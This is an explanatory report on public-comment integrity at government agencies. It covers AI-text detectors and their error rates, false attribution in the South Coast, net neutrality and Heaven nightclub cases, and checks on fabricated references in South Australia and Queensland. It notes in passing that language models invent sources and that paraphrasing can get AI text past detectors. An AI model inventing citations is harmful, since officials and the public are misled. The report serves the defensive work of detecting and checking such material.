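Weiss then showed a mix of his machine-written comments and the human ones to 108 online workers who had passed a test on easy examples. They classified 49.63% correctly, about the rate expected by chance. They recognised 31% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the human ones, so they mostly guessed "human". Typing errors and leftover template text such as "[Insert Comment Here]" led many of them to mistake real people for bots.

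The test was difficult. The judges, who were not agency staff, spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, every comment was under 500 characters, and Weiss had already removed the worst machine text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite later research in which people with expertise in AI did recognise machine-written text, but they add that experts cannot read fast enough to keep up with the volume. The experiment is still good evidence that a quick look by an untrained reader is almost no help in detecting AI-written text, and models have improved greatly since GPT-2.

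### What a detector measures

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Many of the older ones measure how predictable the text is. They run it through a language model, record the probability the model gave to each word, and combine the results into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability of each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Language models favour probable words, so low perplexity suggests AI. But people also write predictably, especially when they use stock phrases or a limited vocabulary.

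Other detectors compare the probabilities that two models give to the same text, which helps correct for subjects on which any writer would be predictable. Still others are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

A detector usually gives a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas explain that raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly labeled as AI) but lets more AI text through. They suggest first fixing the highest acceptable false positive rate, say 0.5%, and then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within that limit.

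Plagiarism software shows the copied passage beside its source. AI detectors, however, return a prediction and a score with no evidence that anyone could check, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Someone wrongly flagged therefore has nothing specific to rebut. The document itself occasionally contains firmer evidence of AI use, such as a chatbot's tag in a web link.

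### How often detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited English text. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés. On medium and long passages, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It was also the only detector that could keep the share of human passages wrongly flagged as AI-written within 0.5% without missing much AI text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did less well, and the researchers judged an open-source, RoBERTa-based detector unsuitable for high-stakes use.

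Newer tests found that Pangram rarely flags human text as AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been absent. Pangram flagged 2 pages, while an open model flagged 1,593, or about 8%. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, and both detectors caught every text from three recent language models. But with only 200 human texts, a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives.

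None of these tests used public comments, which are often much shorter than the texts tested. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well on passages under 50 words, but GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable for them.

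Text that a person wrote and AI edited is harder to classify. If someone writes an objection herself and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, it isn't clear whether a detector that flags the result has made a mistake. Some detectors label such text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label. Counting "mixed" labels as AI use too made Pangram's rate much higher but raised GPTZero's only slightly. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers both counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. An agency that tries to catch partial AI use will wrongly accuse more people.

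Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or translated, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, and the open model caught 36%. Because people have ways to hide their AI use, detectors will tend to catch those who saw no reason to hide it.

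### Writers whose first language is not English

Early detectors often mistook non-native English speakers' writing for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The usual explanation is that these writers use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity. Turnitin replied that its own detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, but that still leaves a problem for agencies that receive mostly short comments.

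In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied how wording affects AI-text detectors, using 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and after editing by a native speaker. They tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Both versions of a manuscript had the same author and content, so any change in a detector's score had to come from the wording.

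| Detector | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag text as AI-written and MAGE less likely to, which suggests the two were responding to different features of style. An agency that picked a free detector without testing it could flag nearly every non-native writer. Binoculars shows that such errors are avoidable, but all of these manuscripts were human-written, so the results don't show how much AI text Binoculars would catch. Park and colleagues used the detectors' standard settings and did not test commercial products. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

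Evidence of AI-detection errors for autistic writers is only anecdotal so far. An agency could not easily check its own error rate for them because it doesn't know which commenters are autistic.

### Two dockets at the Federal Communications Commission

In 2026 the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group, ran Pangram on all 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings, 61 on the move from old telephone networks to internet-based ones and 83 on satellite licensing. The institute's article, *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, reports that Pangram classified 131 comments (91%) as fully human. Pangram found some sign of AI in the other 13 and labelled two of those, one in each proceeding, as fully AI-generated. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the article from a researcher's prompts.

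Pangram also scores overlapping sections of each document separately. It flagged 45 of 972 sections in the telephone docket and 11 of 919 in the satellite docket. In one satellite company's filing, the first seven sections scored 4% or less, but many of the later ones scored above 50%, including a numbered list of proposals at 79%. The Institute concludes that lawyers probably wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the more routine parts. That is plausible, but routine legal prose is also more predictable, so some of the high scores could be errors.

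The sample is very small. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag one or two of 144 human-written comments, about as many as Pangram labelled fully AI-generated. The comments also came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which can pay people to write them. The Institute notes that AI is more likely to appear in dockets that attract mass campaigns. The test is reasonable evidence that AI did not write most of the technical comments in these two proceedings, but it provides very little evidence about a docket with 100,000 comments from the public.

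### Estimating the AI share of a whole file

Researchers who want to know how common AI text is don't need to classify each document. They can treat the whole file as a mixture:

word pattern in the file = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × AI pattern,

and find the share α that fits best. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the file, α is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. The real method uses many words at once.

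Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied such a method to 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). The estimated share of AI-assisted text was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which must have been error. It reached 15.3% by August 2023, then grew slowly to 17.7% by August 2024.

These figures are relevant to the dispute over why complaints to the Bureau have risen. Total complaints grew by 92% in 2024, but the estimated AI share hardly changed. If the sample was representative, roughly four-fifths of that growth would have come from complaints without detectable AI text. But the sample covers less than a quarter of the complaints received, and Liang and colleagues warn that text from newer models may be harder to detect. The data also end before complaints doubled again in 2025.

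An agency could use this method to track AI use without accusing anyone. It could also run a detector on comments it received before ChatGPT, since nearly every flag would be a false positive. If 3,000 old comments produced 30 flags, the false positive rate on the agency's own kind of material would be about 1%, a more useful figure than any vendor's.

### Why many flags can be wrong

Even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags if most comments are human-written. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are AI-written, and its detector catches 90% of those, or 450. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written comments, so 83% of its 545 flags are right. With a rate of 5%, it flags 475 human-written comments, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

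| AI-written, of 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 450 | 1 | over 99% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 1,800 | 5% | 1,620 | 410 | 80% |

The row with a rate of 0.01% roughly matches Pangram 4's rate on old web pages. If Pangram 4 did as well on comments, wrong flags would be rare. In the row with 1,800 AI-written comments, the AI-written share is close to what Liang and colleagues estimated for consumer complaints. This row shows that flags are more likely to be right as AI use spreads. A detector's flags can therefore be fairly reliable on one docket and mostly wrong on another.

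An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 human writers are not native speakers, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but non-native speakers receive 50 of the 92 or so wrong flags, even though they are only about a tenth of the writers.

A second detector is a weaker check than a high agreement rate suggests. Pew Research Center ran two Pangram models on 62,370 web pages, and they agreed on 96%. But two detectors will often agree by chance when most pages are human-written. Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.61 out of 1, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. Pew cautions against treating the label on any one page as definitive.

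### What a flag can justify

When a detector flags a comment as AI-written, staff can reasonably check its references sooner, because language models invent sources and the agency may be about to rely on one. Staff can also look for reworded copies of the same text. If the flag is wrong, neither step harms the sender as long as it doesn't delay the decision.

Staff should give a comment's content more weight than a flag from an AI detector. If a comment cites a study that could change the rule, staff need to find the study whether or not the comment was flagged. Who wrote a comment hardly matters if it only expresses support. Flags are most useful for deciding which references to check first when more of them look important than staff can check at once.

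A flag can't justify rejecting a comment or giving it less weight. Brookings notes that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that the commenter be a person, and a person can submit text that a model drafted. Brookings also doubts it would be fair for staff to read flagged comments more sceptically. A better detector would not remove this objection, because even a correct flag shows only how the sender produced the text. The agency would still have to check the facts.

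AI comments tend to differ from human ones in substance. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, up to GPT-5, to comment on proposed rules and compared the results with what people had written. The style was similar, but real commenters had made only 18% to 30% of the models' points. GPT-5 mini opposed the proposal in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for people, and rarely argued from experience. These results don't show that comments people draft with AI are usually bland or safe for officials to skip, because the models in the study had no real person's views to work from. Someone who tells a chatbot how the mooring fee would affect her fishing business gives it her own views and experience to use.

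In *Whose voice counts*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) suggest that language models may help ordinary people understand dense policy documents and write effective comments, although groups that are already well represented may benefit more. The complaint data give some support to the idea that ordinary people benefit. Liang and colleagues estimated AI use at 19.9% in areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. The gap is small and describes places rather than individuals, but it means a rule against AI text would probably affect less educated complainants at least as much as more educated ones.

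Agencies that use detectors should also tell people so. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* that agencies publish their policies on all three kinds of comment. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 would provide for human- and machine-readable labels on mass comments, and for policies on how agencies post and consider computer-generated comments. Labeling mass comments is fairly safe, since anyone can compare the texts. But a public "AI-generated" label based on a detector's score would accuse a named person of using AI, and that person would have no practical way to disprove it.

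## Confirming that the named person sent the submission

To find out whether a comment is falsely attributed, meaning that the person named neither sent nor approved it, an agency usually has to ask that person. Even a perfect AI-text detector could not show whether Ana, the boat owner, sent the comment filed in her name. In the best-known recent case, an air-quality regulator in Southern California asked people whether they had sent the comments filed in their names, and almost nobody answered.

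### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have had to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district expected the cleaner air to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

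Before the board voted, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times, in an investigation also published by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick. The Washington, D.C., company runs advocacy campaigns and advertises its platform as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which is roughly 25 people for every email the district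 received.

On 6 June 2025, after about 250 people joined the meeting, the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. It then voted 7 to 4 to consider milder options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. By March 2026 it had not said when it would return to them.

Staff had noticed that some of the emails were odd. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several emails under different names came from a single CiviClick address, although a platform that sends messages for its users might do this with their permission. The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district decided it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

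Campaigners who had supported the rules asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. State lawmakers also wrote to the attorney general, as Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports. Nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case that March. The district said it was considering "more aggressive" checks on senders and a secure portal for future comments.

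### What is proved about AI, consent and the vote

Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent. Despite its headline, the Government Technology article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The district examined the emails' language and metadata, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

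People who repeated the story often dropped this uncertainty. *SB 1159* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from associations of cities and counties. The associations wrote that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails, and that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the emails, when only three had said so.

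Those three denials are good evidence that at least some emails went out without the named person's knowledge. They don't establish who was responsible or how often it happened.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed that they made a "massive difference", but he was describing his own work in a sponsored article. Board members also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Members raised concerns about costs and the electricity grid. Nobody has shown that the emails decided the vote, though they could have, since the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them.

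### What five replies can show

The three denials make up 60% of the replies but only 1.7% of the 172 people contacted. The true share depends on the 167 people who did not answer:

false share of the sample = (3 + 167 × q) / 172,

where q is the share of those 167 who had neither sent nor approved the email.

| q | False emails in the sample | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2% |
| 10% | about 20 | 11% |
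| 50% | about 87 | 50% |
| 100% | 170 | 99% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of people who did not reply, which was 97% here. Contacting 1,720 people would have left the gap just as wide if the response rate had been the same.

The 60% figure would be a fair estimate if those who didn't reply resembled the five who did, but they could easily differ. Someone whose name was misused may be alarmed enough to write back, while a genuine sender may ignore an unexpected message from a government security team. If people with misused names were four times as likely to reply as genuine senders, the same five replies would suggest that about 27% of the submissions were false. But a forger may pair a real name with an address that doesn't work, so the person never gets the message. If genuine senders were four times as likely to reply, the estimate would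 be about 86%.

Even without any such difference, five replies are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

The 172 may also not be representative of the other emails. If staff chose the ones that looked strangest, the sample would exaggerate the problem. Some denials may also be mistaken, because the person may have forgotten clicking a button in an online campaign, or someone else in the household may have filled in the form.

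### Designing a better check

A better check would compare a random sample of comments from the campaign with a random sample from outside it. The outside sample would show how often ordinary commenters forget or deny what they sent. If 5% of them do, a 5% denial rate in the campaign is no sign of fraud.

Staff should contact the named person within days of receiving the comment, while the person still remembers whether they sent it. The message should include the full comment and let the person answer that they sent it, allowed someone else to send it, did neither or can't remember. Where possible, staff should find a postal address or phone number independently, because a forger who supplied the email address can also answer from it. Looking up contact details costs more than using the email address supplied, and some people will find it intrusive.

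The agency should put most of its effort into people who don't answer at first. Suppose it contacts 400 people and 100 reply, 40 of whom deny sending the comment. It then picks 60 of the 300 silent people at random and tries them repeatedly by post and phone. It reaches 54, and 9 of those (about 17%) deny sending it. At that rate, about 50 of all 300 would deny it. The estimate for the whole sample is therefore (40 + 50)/400, or about 23%, far below the 40% among the first replies.

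Only six people in the follow-up group have not been confirmed or ruled out as senders. The estimate would fall to 21% if all six were genuine senders and rise to 29% if none were. Sampling error would widen this range somewhat, but it would still be much more useful than a range of 2% to 99%.

The agency can also ask the organiser for evidence of consent, such as the page people saw, the time of each click and the internet address it came from. A campaign with real supporters should already have much of this. These records can be forged, so the agency would need to check a few with the named people.

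### Similar cases in California, Washington and London

When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were referring to. Takemura reports that CiviClick faces scrutiny over that campaign too.

The Bay Area Air District, around San Francisco, received disputed emails while it was considering air pollution rules. A group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, had used a platform called Speak4 to email board members. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reported that residents denied sending the emails, and the Sierra Club, which campaigns for clean heating, cites at least ten cases that the newspaper confirmed. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, states that at least 85 emails came from a software company and not from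 concerned locals. However, some of the people named in those emails may have let the company send them. Ten denials among 85 emails would mean that about 12% or more were false, and the rest are unresolved. Speak4 advertises AI features, but that doesn't establish that it used them here.

In spring 2026, district staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year, and Green reports that regulators had taken note of the local opposition. Green also found that Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. That payment came after the Chronicle exposed the disputed emails in March, so it is weak evidence that Chevron funded them.

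A federal case from the same year involved far more comments but showed no sign of AI. The US Department of Labor had proposed a rule on choosing investments for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts many Americans have through their employers. Kilberg, Richman and colleagues count more than 47,000 comments on the proposal in *U.S. DOL's 401(k) Rule*. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 that supported it, and Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises the findings. Each of these comments copied one of five templates word for word and gave no personal information beyond a name. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative said that the person had not sent the comment.

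Some of the names belonged to people who had died. An agency can check names against death records without needing anyone to reply, but it could mistake a living commenter for a dead person with the same name, especially if the comment has no address. Bloomberg also contacted more than two dozen firms and groups that supported the rule to ask who had organised the comments, and none said they knew. The five unvaried templates look like ordinary form letters, which can be written without a language model.

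In London, AI use is more likely but still not firmly established. After the police asked Westminster City Council to review the licence of Heaven, a well-known LGBT nightclub, the council received many complaints about the club, supposedly from local residents. Philip Kolvin, the club's barrister, argues that AI had plainly written the emails because they were variants of one another. That is consistent with AI use, but a person or an older program can also reword text, and Kolvin was acting for one side. A petition with more than 2,000 signatures was suspicious because four first names accounted for about a quarter of them (144 Ryans, 128 Zoes, 124 Theos and 116 Olivias).

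Kolvin says the council refused to investigate and admitted all the material, so the owner had to gather evidence that the residents were invented while also defending the licence. The licensing sub-committee discounted the complaints. On 16 April 2026, a local businessman admitted in court that he had created two of the emails and that they were false. *Heaven nightclub*, from Kolvin's chambers, 11KBW, calls this the first known conviction of its kind under the Licensing Act 2003. The conviction doesn't establish who sent the other emails.

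The English offence covers a false statement however the person wrote it. California's new law, enacted on 30 September 2026, is narrower. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person has submitted information to a government agency. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the campaign used AI, which remains unsettled in both Californian cases. Prosecutors would need another law to charge someone who copied names into a form letter by hand. Members of Congress have also proposed federal rules on computer-generated comments.

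The law also lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide. The Assembly committee describes that requirement as covering audio, images and video, so the tools may be little help with a plain-text email.

### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The largest known case of false attribution is the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality docket. When the Commission proposed repealing rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it received more than 22 million comments. In a 2021 report, the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

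Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of them. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters online, often by offering rewards such as gift cards. Several instead used names and addresses they already had and falsely claimed that those people had consented. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality under made-up names. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million of those with automated software.

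The software that produced these 18 million comments was much simpler than a modern language model. Some of it filled in templates like the one Jeff Kao found, and the student's program could generate names automatically.

The Attorney General could reach firmer conclusions than the South Coast district because investigators obtained records from the contractors that supplied the comments, showing what they had done, instead of relying on millions of people to answer an email. Three of the contractors agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in total. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies that paid for the comments had known about the fraud.

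Few agencies can compel companies to produce such records. When a regulator has strong signs of false attribution, it may do better to preserve the original emails and metadata and pass them to a prosecutor than to keep emailing the people named.

### What each check costs honest filers

Email confirmation is a cheap way to prevent some false comments. The agency sends a link to the address on the comment and waits for someone to click it. If a forger used another person's name and real email address, the link would go to that person. But a click only shows that someone controls the address, so a forger could register thousands of addresses and have a program click every link.

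Some honest people would miss the confirmation email because it went to a spam folder or arrived shortly before the deadline. Others have no email account. If 10% of 20,000 genuine commenters never clicked the link, an agency that rejected unconfirmed comments would exclude 2,000 of them. It would be better to keep those comments and mark them as unconfirmed. Staff could still consider the arguments without treating the number of comments as a measure of public opinion.

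A receipt with a link for reporting misuse is less work for honest filers, who can ignore it. It would give the agency a list of denials but not an estimate of the share of submissions that are false, because someone who doesn't respond may or may not have sent the submission. A public search page can reach people whose correct address the agency doesn't have. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* provides one for the South Coast comments, but it tells visitors that fossil fuel interests may have fabricated some of them, which could encourage people who have forgotten a genuine comment to deny it. An official version should use neutral wording and show results only to someone who already knows the name and part of the address, so that it doesn't become a directory of people's political views.

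Sampling bothers far fewer people, since an agency that contacts 400 of 20,000 commenters leaves the other 98% alone. But the agency can't tell which of the unchecked comments are false. If a fifth of the sample was false, it shouldn't throw out the whole campaign, because that would also discard comments from the four-fifths who did nothing wrong.

Identity checks would stop more impersonation but place a much heavier burden on people who file. The South Coast district is considering human verification for all comments, but a test that only proves someone is human would let a campaign worker file under any name. Checking a passport or a government digital identity would be far more effective, and digital identity could also support limits on how much each person files. But people might give up if they lack documents or digital skills, or if they fear an employer or a landlord.

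Two civil liberties groups objected to the California bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately separate real from fraudulent comments without invading commenters' privacy, and pointed out that people can speak at local meetings in California without giving their real names. The First Amendment Coalition warned that questioning people about AI use could discourage them from taking part. The legislature added protection for people who use AI to help with their own submissions, including as assistive technology, as long as the volume stays close to what a person would ordinarily send.

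Planning Magazine quotes Kelly Hickler, a planner who worries about data leaks and suggests asking only for a small detail, such as a ZIP code. Nearly everyone could easily provide one, and the check would catch a careless forger, but it would do little against a contractor with a marketing list, which probably includes ZIP codes. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback, suggests letting people remain anonymous after they pass validation. This would protect commenters from their neighbours and employers, but the agency would still have to store their details securely.

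Fully anonymous filing avoids the problem of stolen names, and Regulations.gov already allows it. An anonymous harbour engineer can still point out that emptier moorings will let the channel silt up, and staff can check this without knowing who wrote it. But a thousand anonymous objections are almost no evidence of how many people object. To find that out, a board should run a proper survey or sample the named comments.

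Anonymous submissions are a problem when a decision depends on the sender's own experience. A complaint that a nightclub keeps a resident awake matters only if the resident exists and lives close enough to hear the music. Kolvin suggests that licensing officers should treat AI use as a risk factor and refuse representations sent by encrypted email. Both tests would count against honest people, including those who use AI because they struggle with English. Missing contact details and implausible patterns of names are better reasons to look closer. Kolvin also proposes a basic check that the person is real. A phone call and proof of address are a modest request when a complaint could close a business.

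## Checking references in planning, permit and inquiry submissions

A resident can confirm that she sent an objection under her own name and still have cited a study that does not exist, so officials have to check the sources separately from the sender. They can often find out whether the sources are real, though they can rarely prove that AI wrote the document.

### Checking a single reference

Staff can check a reference in four steps, starting with the quickest.

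1. Open the link or look up the identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Court judgments and planning appeal decisions have reference numbers of their own. The link has to lead to the cited work and not just to a working page.
2. Search for the exact title, first in a general search engine and then wherever that kind of document normally appears, such as a scholarly index for an article or the council's website for a local report.
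3. Compare the author, journal or publisher, and year with those of the work found.
4. Read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the claim. If the submission quotes the source, search the source for the quoted words.

A dead link is weak evidence that a source was made up, because organisations often move or delete pages. A web archive may show whether the page once existed. Google Scholar includes student papers and articles from dubious journals, and it sometimes lists a work only because another document cited it. Staff should find the work itself before they count it as real.

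The steps can reveal four faults, which call for different responses.

| Fault | Example | How staff find it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such source | An article that no journal published | Title search | Ask the sender for a copy, and give the reference no weight if none arrives |
| Wrong details | A real article under the wrong author's name | Comparing the details | Correct the reference and read the article |
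| Real source misdescribed | A study of one effect cited as proof of another | Reading the source | Rely on what the study found |
| Non-existent place or authority | A report about a wind farm that nobody built | Searching a map or official register | Ask the sender what they meant, and look for a real equivalent |

It can be hard to tell an invented source from a real one with wrong details. Nature (2026) describes a citation that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted without formal publication) he had put online in 2021, but it listed Nature as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. Cabanac suspected that AI had made up the citation. Whether a real document supports the claim matters more to an official than whether the citation was invented. If the preprint supports the claim, the official can use it and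 ignore the faulty citation.

Officials should be slow to call a source fabricated. A wildlife survey from 1994 may exist only on paper in a county archive, where no online search would find it. It is safer to write that staff could not find the source, list where they looked, and ask the sender for a copy. Someone who has read the source can often send it within minutes, and the request shifts some of the work from staff to anyone who copied the reference from a chatbot without looking it up.

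A claim can also be true even if its reference is invented. A resident may know that her lane floods every winter and cite a nonexistent hydrology paper to make the point sound more official. The planning officer should ignore the paper but still check the flood map.

### The algal bloom list in South Australia

Government agencies in South Australia had to do a lot of work to check a short list of references supplied by a legislator. A harmful algal bloom began off the state's coast in March 2025, and Frank Pangallo, a Liberal member of the state parliament, suggested that Adelaide's desalination plant might be responsible. At a parliamentary committee hearing on 26 August, he offered his references to an official, Professor Doroudi, to show that he was not repeating a conspiracy theory.

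The one-page list named four articles and gave web addresses for three. None of the addresses led to the article named, according to *Dodgy documents Tarzia must muzzle his watchdog*, a government press release from the Premier of South Australia. Scientists at the state's research institute, SARDI, and staff at other agencies then searched academic databases. They found no papers that matched the titles, authors and dates on the list, though some real papers had similar titles and different authors, according to government minister Tom Koutsantonis in the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Information*.

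One of the four references gave the wrong author and the wrong journal. Pangallo had cited a review of algal blooms and desalination plants by M. L. Richlen in the journal *Harmful Algae*. The article was not in the issue he cited, and Richlen, a researcher at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States, confirmed in writing that she had not written it. Pangallo apologised in the Parliament of South Australia's *Budget and Finance Committee* (2025) and named the real author as Ghazay F. Alotaibi, whose review had appeared in a different journal under almost the same title.

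Even with the author corrected, the paper did not support Pangallo's argument, which needed evidence that a desalination plant could cause a bloom. The government pointed out in a second press release, the Premier of South Australia's *Libs dodgy document scandal deepens*, that Alotaibi's review is about the harm blooms do to desalination plants. The paper's title, which refers to the "potential impacts" of blooms on desalination facilities, supports the government's reading. An official who corrected only the author and journal would have accepted a real paper as evidence for the wrong claim.

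Pangallo also tabled two papers by Mohamed Gomaa and colleagues about blooms near desalination plants on the Red Sea. They are closer to his argument, but a bloom near a plant may have another cause, and one paper's title names low diversity as the trigger. Someone would have to read both papers to know whether they support him. South Australia's environmental regulator had already reported that its monitoring gave no evidence of a causal link with the Adelaide plant.

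Pangallo told parliament that his mistake "did not cost taxpayers a cent". He left out the time public employees spent searching for his papers, though nobody has published the number of hours. An ordinary check would probably take less time, because the government was demanding that Pangallo resign from the committee and so had a political reason to be thorough.

The evidence that Pangallo used AI comes largely from his opponents. Koutsantonis said Pangallo had first blamed an administrative error, then his staff, and finally admitted using an AI application to compile the list. Pangallo himself told parliament it was an administrative error. The government's account was not always fair to him. The Premier of South Australia's *Pangallo comes up empty handed* attacked him for bringing no new papers to the next committee meeting, although he had tabled three in parliament the week before.

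Richlen's reply suggests that when an important reference names a living researcher, staff can ask that person whether the paper exists. An email may settle the question when hours of searching cannot, but researchers would soon stop answering if every agency wrote to them about every doubtful citation.

### The Oakey wind farm

In 2025 Rainforest Reserves Australia, a conservation group that campaigns against wind and solar projects, opposed the Moonlight Range wind farm, an A$1 billion project of up to 88 turbines near Rockhampton in Queensland. The state's planning agency had approved the project in December 2024, but the next month the Deputy Premier, Jarrod Bleijie, began a process that let him take over the decision. The group's objections therefore went to the part of government deciding on the project.

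*Rainforest Reserves Australia Questioned Over Submissions Against Moonlight Range Wind Farm* (Beavan, 2025) reports that two of the group's submissions described "widespread contamination" at a nonexistent Oakey Wind Farm and named three nonexistent government bodies, including an "Australian Regional Planning Commission". At a Senate hearing that November, Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah said seven of the 15 references in the group's submission were completely false, according to RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?*.

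The error in the Oakey claim would be easy to miss because Oakey is a real Queensland town where firefighting foam from an army base did contaminate the groundwater. An official who searched for "Oakey contamination" would have found plenty of genuine reports. Only a search for the wind farm itself, for example in the state's planning records, would have revealed the mistake.

The group's vice-president, Steven Nowakowski, told the senators that a person had written the submission and AI had edited it, though he said he had not written it himself. The group blamed the Oakey passage on a "metadata error". That explanation is hard to accept, because metadata is information about a file, such as its author and date, and an error there would not add a contaminated wind farm to the text.

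It also said that the names of the non-existent agencies reflected old department names. That is partly plausible, because Queensland had an Environmental Protection Agency until 2009, when the state merged it into a larger department. But Ananda-Rajah said the group had cited an EPA report from 2018. Staff should therefore check that a cited agency existed on the date of the document attributed to it.

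The group said that it had corrected the errors in final versions, which it uploaded on 17 October 2025. The deadline for submissions had been 14 March, according to the group's campaign page (Rainforest Reserves Australia, *Moonlight Range wind complex*, 2025). The government had cancelled the project in May, so the corrections came five months too late to inform that decision.

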